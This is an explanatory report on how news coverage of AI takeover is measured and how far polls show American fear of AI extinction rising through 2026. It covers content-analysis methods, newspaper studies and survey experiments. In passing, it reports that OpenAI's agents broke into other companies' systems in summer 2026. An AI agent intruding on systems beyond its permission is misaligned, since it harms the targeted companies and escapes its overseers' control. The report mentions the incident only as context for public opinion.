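A content analysis starts with choosing which articles to collect. A simple search for "AI" also returns stories about Air India. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, retrieved 48,201 articles from 12 news organisations and kept only the 8,924 that were about artificial intelligence. Paywalls are a bigger problem. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* leaves out the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* because they require a subscription. It also excludes 4,827 duplicate articles. Removing duplicates makes sense for a study of language, but it understates how often readers see a story that dozens of outlets have copied from one agency.

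Next, the researchers write a codebook, a set of rules for what belongs in each category. Takeover is hard to define. An article about pausing AI development may never mention extinction, even if fear of extinction motivated the proposal. Such articles matter, since *Method, Mind, and Morality* identifies whether to slow AI down or speed it up as part of one of the three main debates about the technology. An article about autonomous weapons, on the other hand, may describe machines that kill people exactly as an army ordered. The researchers also have to decide whether a single sentence about takeover near the end of an article is enough to count it.

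People used to do all the coding by hand. Recent studies often give the job to a language model and have people label a few hundred items to check its work. *Precision* is the share of the items the model flagged that really belong in the category. *Recall* is the share of the items belonging there that the model found. Researchers often combine the two into one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

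A perfect coder scores 1, and the score drops quickly if either number is low.

Human coders need checking too, usually by having two of them label the same items. Simple percentage agreement is misleading for a rare subject. Suppose two people each read the same 100 articles and mark five as takeover stories, but have no choices in common. They still agree on 90 of the 100 articles. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

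$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often the coders disagreed, and $D_e$ is how often they would have disagreed if they had assigned the same labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two readers in this example would score about −0.05 because they didn't agree on any takeover story.

The share of news coverage that is about AI takeover can depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose a newspaper publishes 10,000 articles in a month, of which 500 are about AI, 150 describe some AI risk, and 15 describe a takeover. Takeover then appears in 0.15% of all articles, 3% of AI articles, and 10% of AI risk articles. Most articles about privacy or copyright mention the risk only in the body, so only 40 AI headlines mention any danger. But takeover makes a good headline, and 12 of the 15 takeover articles use it. Takeover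 therefore accounts for 30% of the AI headlines that mention a danger.

| Takeover as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all articles | 15 of 10,000 | 0.15% |
| articles about AI | 15 of 500 | 3% |
| AI articles that describe a risk | 15 of 150 | 10% |
| AI headlines | 12 of 500 | 2.4% |
| AI headlines that mention a danger | 12 of 40 | 30% |

All five percentages are correct. Presumably the newspaper's editor would quote the first and a critic would quote the last. None measures what people read, because a front-page takeover story counts the same as one that hardly anybody saw.

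### Three decades of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record. Fast and Horvitz found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" in over 3 million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. Three Mechanical Turk workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was losing control of powerful AI.

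Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, less than 3% of the paragraphs in their search results. The share was probably a little higher among paragraphs that were actually about AI, because the results also included paragraphs about robots with no AI in them.

They counted a concern if at least one of the three workers had ticked it. To test this rule, they themselves checked the paragraphs about military uses of AI. About 81% of the paragraphs with at least one tick were correctly labelled. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but also excluded 41% of the correctly labelled paragraphs. If the workers were about as accurate on loss of control, the true number of mentions would be closer to 190 than 231, not counting any that all three workers missed.

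Stories about losing control of AI were rare, but their share of the newspaper's AI articles was more than three times as high in the 2010s as in the 1980s. AI coverage as a whole also rose steeply from late 2009, so the number of these stories grew even faster than their share. A regular reader in 2015 would have seen many more of them than before, though they still did not make up most of the coverage. Concern in the newspaper that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

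Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period. The ratio is approximate because the workers who classified the articles agreed only 70% of the time. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites another analysis of tone that also did not support the idea that AI news was negative. Both analyses predate ChatGPT.

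### After ChatGPT

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 British newspaper headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023. They identified themes by reading the headlines rather than using fixed categories. The largest theme, "Impending Danger", had 248 headlines (37%). Another 26% explained what AI was or announced a new product, and 11% reported actual mistakes or misuse, such as a chatbot failing a French philosophy exam. Headlines about benefits made up 13% in the paper's table but 11% in its text.

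The 37% figure is probably the best evidence for the complaint that AI news is alarmist, but it covers more than takeover stories. Roe and Perkins's examples of "Impending Danger" include the *Daily Mail*'s "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" as well as a report of Musk's warning of "annihilation". The share for takeover alone must therefore be smaller.

The share of AI headlines in this category was not clearly lower in the serious newspapers than in the tabloids. It was 47% in *The Times* and 29% in the *Daily Mail*, although the *Mail*'s figure is based on only about thirty headlines. Roe and Perkins found no clear difference between left-wing and right-wing newspapers.

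The timing of the collection may also have affected the mixture of headlines. The pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google both fell within these five months, and the collection ended on the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction. The monthly number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* covers the full text of 5,846 articles from 18 free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The share of articles that used language of danger in at least one sentence about AI rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it.

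The share rose fairly modestly, but the number of articles rose much more, from a monthly average of 132 to 842. Multiplying these averages by the shares gives about 50 articles a month with some language of danger before the launch and about 377 after it. So readers may have felt surrounded by alarming stories mainly because there were so many more stories about AI. However, the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, so some of this growth could be an artefact.

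You can't tell from a word such as "warn" what the warning is about, as in the researchers' example "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" To find out what the dangers were, two coders each read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. The share in which AI was the source of the danger roughly doubled, from 35% to 64% for one coder and from 31% to 67.5% for the other. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams.

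The rest came partly from threats that were very broad or unspecified. These rose from 13% to 28% of the sentences for one coder and from 16% to 30.5% for the other. If an article mentions "the dangers of AI" without saying what they are, a strict coder would leave it out of a count of takeover stories and a generous one might include it. Readers who already fear a takeover could reasonably think that the writer meant one.

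### Which risks the news describes

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) addresses this problem by classifying articles by the harms they describe. It covers 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to summarise and classify the harms. The model identified negative effects of AI in 16,312 articles. The published percentages are shares of those 16,312, and the last column of the table converts them into shares of all 42,853.

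| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety, including abusive images | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

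An article could describe several types of risk, and the researchers left out the types the model recognised poorly. The existential type included human extinction, loss of control leading to war, and AI that works against human interests, which is close to what most people would call takeover. Economic risks alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles that reported harm, more than three times as many as existential risks.

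Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly (alpha = 0.97), but GPT-4o made many mistakes, with an average $F_1$ score of only 0.60 against their labels. Allaham and colleagues therefore kept just the six types of harm for which its recall was at least 0.7, though its precision for some of these was only in the low to mid 0.60s. False positives raise the measured share of a harm and missed cases lower it, so the two kinds of error partly cancel out. If precision for existential risk was 0.65 and recall was 0.7, the true share would be about $7.24 \times 0.65 / 0.7$, or 6.7% of the articles reporting harm. If the press had written mostly about extinction, errors of this size could not have produced such a low measured share.

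Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, where it made up 9.0% of the articles reporting harm. The share was 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. Outlets on the political right gave it slightly more attention than those on the left, 9.1% against 6.8%. The share was much higher among right-wing outlets in Oceania, at 23.1%, but there were very few of these articles. The researchers' percentages for this group would fit a sample of only 13 articles, three of them about existential risk.

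The results depend heavily on how harms are categorized. Allaham and colleagues also studied six countries, using the same news database and months as in their larger study but a different list of harms. In the United States, 20.0% of the articles reporting harm fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", about three times the North American figure for existential risk in the larger study. This category also covers ordinary malfunctions, so the higher figure does not mean that American newspapers wrote three times as much about extinction.

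Safety still ranked behind economic and environmental harm (37.3%) and deliberate misuse (31.1%), and was about level with discrimination and misinformation. Within the safety category, left-wing outlets tended to write about what AI systems could not do reliably, while right-wing outlets focused on dangerous capabilities that might cause mass harm or extinction. Two outlets with the same "safety" score could therefore give readers quite different worries. Right-wing outlets spent even more of their coverage on misuse (43.1%), including complaints that the government would use AI to promote left-wing views.

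These samples include only articles that were free online, and for the 27-country study, the researchers could download about a quarter of the articles they wanted. If newspapers with paywalls cover AI takeover more or less than free ones do, the true share will differ from the share in these samples.

### Whether AI news is unusually gloomy

A newspaper's coverage of AI can be negative simply because most of its coverage is negative. Piper and Pearman tested for this using news from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to judge the tone of each AI article and state its moral, the lesson a reader would take from it. They compared these articles with 4,000 others from the same search that were mainly about something else.

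In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But the share was higher still among the North American comparison articles, at 40.8%. The comparison articles came from a search for AI, so they are not a random sample of all news.

North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, so a more negative tone seems to account for about two-thirds of it. The words that most distinguished the North American morals included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which sound more like complaints about companies than fear of machines. Stories connecting AI with politics were the most negative, while those about healthcare and finance were generally more positive.

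An earlier study of only 57 articles found a similar pattern in newspaper coverage of the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Chinese newspapers presented AlphaGo as non-threatening more often than American ones did, according to Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), who describe the study in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They also report that regional newspapers drove the rise in Sanguinetti and Palomo's "AI anxiety index" after ChatGPT's launch, which a sample of famous national newspapers would have missed.

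Both of Allaham and colleagues' studies used GPT-4o to code articles, and Piper and Pearman's used GPT-4o and Gemini. If GPT-4o systematically miscodes stories about AI danger, the error would affect all three studies, so their broad agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

### Coverage since 2024

The counts that separate existential risk from other risks stop in October 2024. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) covers AI risk in general through the end of 2025, but only in the *Wall Street Journal*. The share of the newspaper's articles that contained at least one term from a list about AI and one from a list about risk rose about 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. If takeover stories had stayed at a constant few percent of AI risk stories, readers would still have seen many more of them in 2025 than in 2016.

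Shen then used software to group the articles into recurring topics and matched these to seven types of risk. Four types appeared regularly: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and economic and environmental harm. The safety of AI systems, the type that would include takeover, was not among them. This fits the other studies, but some coverage of AI safety was probably labeled "misinformation". The peaks in that category mostly came from stories about regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, and about technology companies' voluntary safety commitments.

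No content analysis of the coverage in autumn 2026 seems to have appeared yet. Shen's sample ends about eight months before the same newspaper broke the story of Coxon's resignation. The share of AI articles about takeover that September could easily have been several times the earlier 3%. Researchers could check this by applying the 27-country method to each month of 2026, which would also show whether the share fell as the story aged.

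### Robot pictures and film references

Most of these studies would miss a picture of a killer robot. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) lists images among the devices that frame a story, alongside headlines, quotations and placement. But Roe and Perkins coded only headlines, and the researchers who compared news before and after ChatGPT collected only text. If an article about a text chatbot ran with a picture of a menacing android, as one in the *Sun* did in 2017, these studies would count it as an article about a chatbot.

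The evidence about what the pictures look like is better than the evidence about how common they are. The 2023 guide *Better Images of AI*, by Kanta Dihal and Tania Duarte, describes the usual stock images, including white humanoid robots, glowing brains and a robot's hand reaching for a human one. The guide is meant to advise people who choose pictures, and it doesn't count what newspapers print. To measure how often pictures exaggerate, researchers could code each article's image and text separately, then count how many pictures of robots accompany articles that don't mention robots.

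Fast and Horvitz report that "science fiction" was among the subjects linked to AI in the *New York Times* in every period they studied. The link was strongest in the early 1990s, long before Musk's or Hawking's comments about AI made headlines. "Doomsday" was among the subjects most closely linked to AI between 2010 and 2015, along with driverless vehicles and start-ups. To explain "loss of control" to coders, Fast and Horvitz mentioned Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, and *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a robot that deceives its human tester.

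In a London School of Economics dissertation, Horvathova observes that news stories about AI often refer to the same few fictional ones. Journalists can expect most readers to recognise them. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 American poll in which only 19% of people said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. A reporter can therefore evoke a whole takeover story with the word "Skynet", but a coder following a strict codebook may not count the reference as coverage of AI takeover.

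Robots were in the news long before most people had heard of AI. Fast and Horvitz also read short summaries of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 1986 and found 247 that mentioned robots but only 40 that mentioned AI. In the 1950s the "robots" were mostly guided missiles, and in the 1960s many were spacecraft. The first death that the newspaper attributed to a robot came in the early 1980s, when a robot arm killed a factory worker.

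## How many people fear AI, and how much

Polls in 2026 found that 27%, 45%, 63% or 73% of Americans expected AI to wipe out humanity, saw a risk of it or worried about it, depending on the question. Each figure is probably a fair answer to its question, but the questions were too different for the figures to show a change over time. The two lowest figures come from the spring and the two highest from September, so comparing them by date could give the impression that fear of AI nearly tripled over the summer.

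### Polls taken after the September warnings

Public First, a London polling firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The figure was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Donald Trump's voters.

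The 17% is the oddest of these figures. Hubinger had alarmed the country by putting the chance above 10%, yet one American in six apparently thought the outcome was nearly certain. Some no doubt meant it, but others may have picked the top answer to show that they were very worried.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered the same poll for the technology site Futurism. The headline overstates the poll's findings, since people who see a moderate risk aren't necessarily terrified, and a single poll can't measure the change that "now" implies. When YouGov let people choose any of ten feelings about AI in the spring, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

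Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the highest total, with 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. People who feared both had to choose one, so the 33% is not a count of people who fear a takeover.

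Two other polls that autumn asked about lesser dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. An AI could do that without threatening the species, for example by shutting down a hospital's computers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority.

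### Why the totals differ

The 27% is the share of registered voters who thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as reported in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 of these voters from 29 May to 3 June. The 45% comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026), which asked 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

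| Source | When (2026) | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | extinction is likely | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | risk is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | released 30 September | very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

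One person could give several of these answers without changing her mind. Suppose Ines, the newspaper reader from the Larkfield example, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. She would not call that likely, so she is not in the 27%. She might well call it a moderate risk, which would put her in the 63%. She would also say she was very concerned, because such a chance is horrifying, and that puts her in the 45% and the 73%.

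"Likely" refers only to probability. "Concerned" also covers how bad the outcome would be, so a sensible person can be concerned about something that probably won't happen, such as a house fire. "Moderate risk" is vague enough that one person may use it for a 5% chance and another for 40%.

Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked about concern, but their totals were 28 points apart. Part of the gap probably comes from people who didn't know. YouGov's online form had a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. If YouGov's unsure respondents had divided like everyone else, its total would have been about 54%. The wording must account for some of the rest, since "could potentially threaten" covers many more outcomes than "will cause the end". September's news may also have added to the gap, but the difference between the two totals can't show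 how much.

Asking specifically about AI may raise the total too. In early 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that any technology would end the human race, and 41% were. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the 45% for AI alone. Sampling error could explain a difference that small, but people also tend to find a danger more plausible when someone names a specific cause.

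Time limits also matter. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, while the *Politico* question had no deadline. In an older YouGov survey, 51% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, from any cause. People who believe this may readily agree that AI could be the cause.

Some survey questions show only which dangers people think are more likely than others. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war. That 55% may include people who thought extinction very unlikely but still picked the causes that seemed most likely to them.

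### What changed, and what didn't

To find out whether fear grew, researchers need to ask similar people the same question at different times. Long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, according to Our World in Data. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of voters told Fox News in January 2026 that AI was moving too quickly. The figure was 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64% in an Associated Press poll published in October. Because these results come from different pollsters and different samples, the lower figure in October does not establish that alarm fell after May, a period that includes the most heavily publicised extinction warnings ever made.

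Even with identical questions, two polls will differ a little by chance. The margin of error for a share $p$ of a sample of $n$ people is roughly

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $d$, the design effect, allows for the extra uncertainty that comes from weighting some people's answers more than others'. If pollsters drew many random samples, about 95% of them would land within this margin of the true figure. With 2,064 people, $p$ at 50% and $d$ at 1, the margin is 2.2 points, which is what Public First gave. A May poll by CBS News (2026) happened to have 2,064 people too, but a margin of 2.7 points, presumably because it took weighting into account. The formula assumes random sampling. YouGov recruits volunteers and weights them to resemble the population, and no margin of error covers the possibility that people who join survey panels think differently about AI.

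A change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll. If each poll has a margin of 3.3 points, the margin for the change is $\sqrt{3.3^2+3.3^2}$, or about 4.7 points.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for September starts with a Quinnipiac University Poll from March, which asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. Harm led by 55% to 34%. At the end of September it led by 53% to 34%, so the result barely changed over six months that included Coxon's resignation and the events that followed. The big change came earlier, between April 2025, when only 44% expected more harm, and March 2026. That 11-point rise is far too large to be chance. Over the same period the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so part of the rise probably came from people making up their minds for the first time.

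This question could miss a rise in fear of extinction. A person could become much more afraid of extinction in September and still think that AI will mostly help with everyday tasks in the meantime. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better test if the pollster repeats it.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, has an advantage over most polls because it surveyed largely the same people twice. It covered 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a shift within four months, but it found none in the general outlook.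 Both rounds ended before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, so they provide a baseline for anyone who surveys the same people again.

The longest of these series comes from the Pew Research Center. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

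| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

Nearly all the growth in concern came between 2022 and 2023. After that the national figure hardly moved, although the *Wall Street Journal* published more and more articles about AI risk. This is roughly consistent with Zucker's argument that the media lose influence over an issue as it becomes familiar. But explanations that treat the public as one audience will miss the opposite shifts within the steady total. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

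YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is the best measure of how many people fear a takeover. In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025), and it reached 45% by April 2026. With samples of around 1,100, the six-point rise in the spring of 2025 is only just larger than chance would explain. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a similarly low figure of 36% for late 2024, which makes it more likely that concern did dip and recover. Concern was about as common in April 2026 as in November 2023.

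Fear of extinction seems likely to have risen in September 2026, at least on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from that month, found that 61% of liberals were concerned about this, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, but only 29% of Republicans, called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18–21 September. Polls from the first week of September with the same questions would show how much of the rise came after Coxon's posts.

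### Other possible causes

Even if a pollster had asked the right question on 7 and 21 September and found that concern had risen by ten points, that wouldn't prove the coverage was responsible, because other things happened in the same fortnight. Pew's jump has the same problem on a larger scale. It happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all made the news. A poll taken once a year cannot separate the effects of these events.

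Americans may have become more pessimistic about AI because they tried it and disliked it, rather than because of media coverage. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that Americans became more pessimistic about AI as they used it more, and Quinnipiac found the same pattern between 2025 and 2026. But the people who use AI most are the least pessimistic about it. In the summer Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a bad effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Either using AI doesn't cause pessimism, or it does and the effect is hidden because people who already like AI use it more.

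Concern about extinction, by contrast, was higher among people more familiar with AI. In the older YouGov survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. People who think AI is very powerful probably expect both more benefit and more harm from it, as many of the people who build it do.

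Worry about jobs has risen more clearly than worry about extinction. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs over twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and among people under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%. General concern about AI was also growing fastest among people under 30, and worry about jobs looks like a good explanation. It is a poor explanation for the 50-to-64 group, in which more people expected job losses in 2026 than in 2024 but fewer were mainly concerned about AI.

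People also worry more about the labour market than about their own jobs. The share of workers who tell YouGov they are concerned that AI will eliminate their job or reduce their hours has stayed at about 35% since 2023. Quinnipiac did find a rise, from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, when it asked about AI making people's jobs obsolete. In YouGov's April survey, only 2% of people had lost a job, hours or pay to AI, and 74% knew of nobody who had. Most of what people believe about AI and employment must therefore come from sources other than personal experience, and news coverage is a likely one.

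Real events are the hardest cause of public fear to separate from media coverage. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Almost nobody saw these things happen, so they could affect public opinion only through someone's account. If a newspaper reports a break-in accurately and a reader becomes more worried, both the break-in and the report caused the worry. Showing that the media amplified fear would require more, such as evidence that readers worried more than they would have after a complete and accurate account.

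Party politics may be the most neglected influence on public fear of AI. If coverage of AI takeover frightened everyone who saw it, both liberals and conservatives should have become more concerned after 2023. They may have seen different coverage, but they also had different political leaders. Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and called the fear of extinction a hoax. Conservatives who agree with him on most things have a reason to worry less, and liberals who distrust him have a reason to worry more, regardless of media coverage.

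Polls can help estimate a headline's effect if they follow the same people and record what they read. The direct way to isolate that effect is to assign headlines at random, as Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did.

### An earlier survey and other countries

Several years before ChatGPT, most Britons already found the common stories about AI's future worrying. *Scary Robots* (Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, 2019) surveyed a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about eight of these stories, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two, the hopes that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, produced more excitement than concern. The best-known stories were about automation, followed by a takeover, in which AI becomes more powerful than humans. A quarter of the sample thought AI meant robots.

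YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the warnings of September 2026, also shows worry about AI rising in Britain.

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025 and found that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Warnings by Musk, Hinton and others were reported around the world, so they can't by themselves explain such a large gap between rich countries where AI is common. National coverage might be part of the reason, but the gloom that Piper and Pearman found in North American news was not confined to AI. People who distrust their institutions in general may also distrust AI for the same reasons.

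### Belief without priority

In the poll by *The Argument*, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it was likely and did list AI. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely listed AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to voters' priorities.

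The headline's "don't care" goes too far, since an issue can be someone's third priority. Voters may also leave it off the list for reasons that have little to do with indifference. Some may expect extinction in a century and have more immediate worries, such as rent. Others may doubt that voting would help. Few people in the Associated Press poll thought either party was better at handling AI, and Cave and colleagues' respondents felt that they had no control over how AI developed. Many of the 27% may also not have held the belief very firmly, and may have given the pollster an answer they hadn't thought about before and wouldn't think about again.

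Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, feared it would take a crisis to move AI up voters' list of top issues. September partly tests this, because it brought enormous attention without a catastrophe. *The Argument* would need to ask its question about top issues again to find out whether attention was enough.

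The intensity of people's concern varies in a similar way to priority. YouGov's April survey covered a long list of possible harms, and respondents were far more likely to be "very concerned" about everyday ones such as deepfakes (63%), privacy (54%) and the replacement of jobs (45%) than about the end of the human race (18%).

In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity believed it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. These results are compatible, because a person can think an executive sincerely fears a product and trust the executive even less for continuing to build it.

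Support for slowing AI down is broad, but its size also depends on the choices people get. *Politico* asked respondents whether developers should pause to reduce the risks because AI was already "good enough", or continue because advanced AI could bring great benefits. 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over full speed apparently want something in between. The CBS poll also found more support for slowing than for stopping. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this delayed development, though this is easy to support in a survey because respondents give up nothing.

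Polls are less useful for learning what people do, because they mostly measure opinions. But people have not stopped using AI. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, although only 21% thought they could trust information from AI at least most of the time. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% had used AI and 23% used it regularly.

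The Annenberg surveys contain one hint that people are drawing back from AI. Between late winter and summer 2026, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes are larger than sampling error would normally produce. However, near-daily use fell most among people under 30, from 25% to 14%, and many of them would have been on summer holiday from school or university. The decline also came too early to be a reaction to the September warnings.

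Organised protest still looked small in October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) illustrated the Associated Press poll with a photograph of people holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. The caption describes them as "a small group".

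## What takeover headlines do to readers in experiments

Reading a few takeover headlines makes people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but doesn't seem to make them much less concerned about near-term harms. The best evidence is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich report three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Other researchers have tested longer articles, a public lecture, pictures of film villains and a whole film, but several of these studies had no control group and almost none checked whether the effect lasted.

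### Why random assignment helps

Polls can't isolate the effect of a headline because people choose their own news. If readers of takeover stories are more afraid of AI than other people, the stories may have frightened them, or they may have clicked because they were already afraid. They may also be younger or more liberal. Pollsters can adjust for such differences only if the poll asked about them.

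A researcher who decides by lottery who reads what avoids this problem. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, prior fear of AI and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If an AI company announces something alarming on the day of the experiment, the news reaches all the groups equally. In its simplest form, the estimated effect is then the difference between two averages:

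$$\hat\beta = \bar{Y}_{\text{headlines}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average answer. Random assignment can still put more anxious people in one group than in another, so researchers also report a P value, which is how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

### Three studies of headlines

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about harms AI does now, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, but they had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

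Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 1 on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi also preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they recorded their predictions in advance. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to present unexpected results as ones they had predicted.

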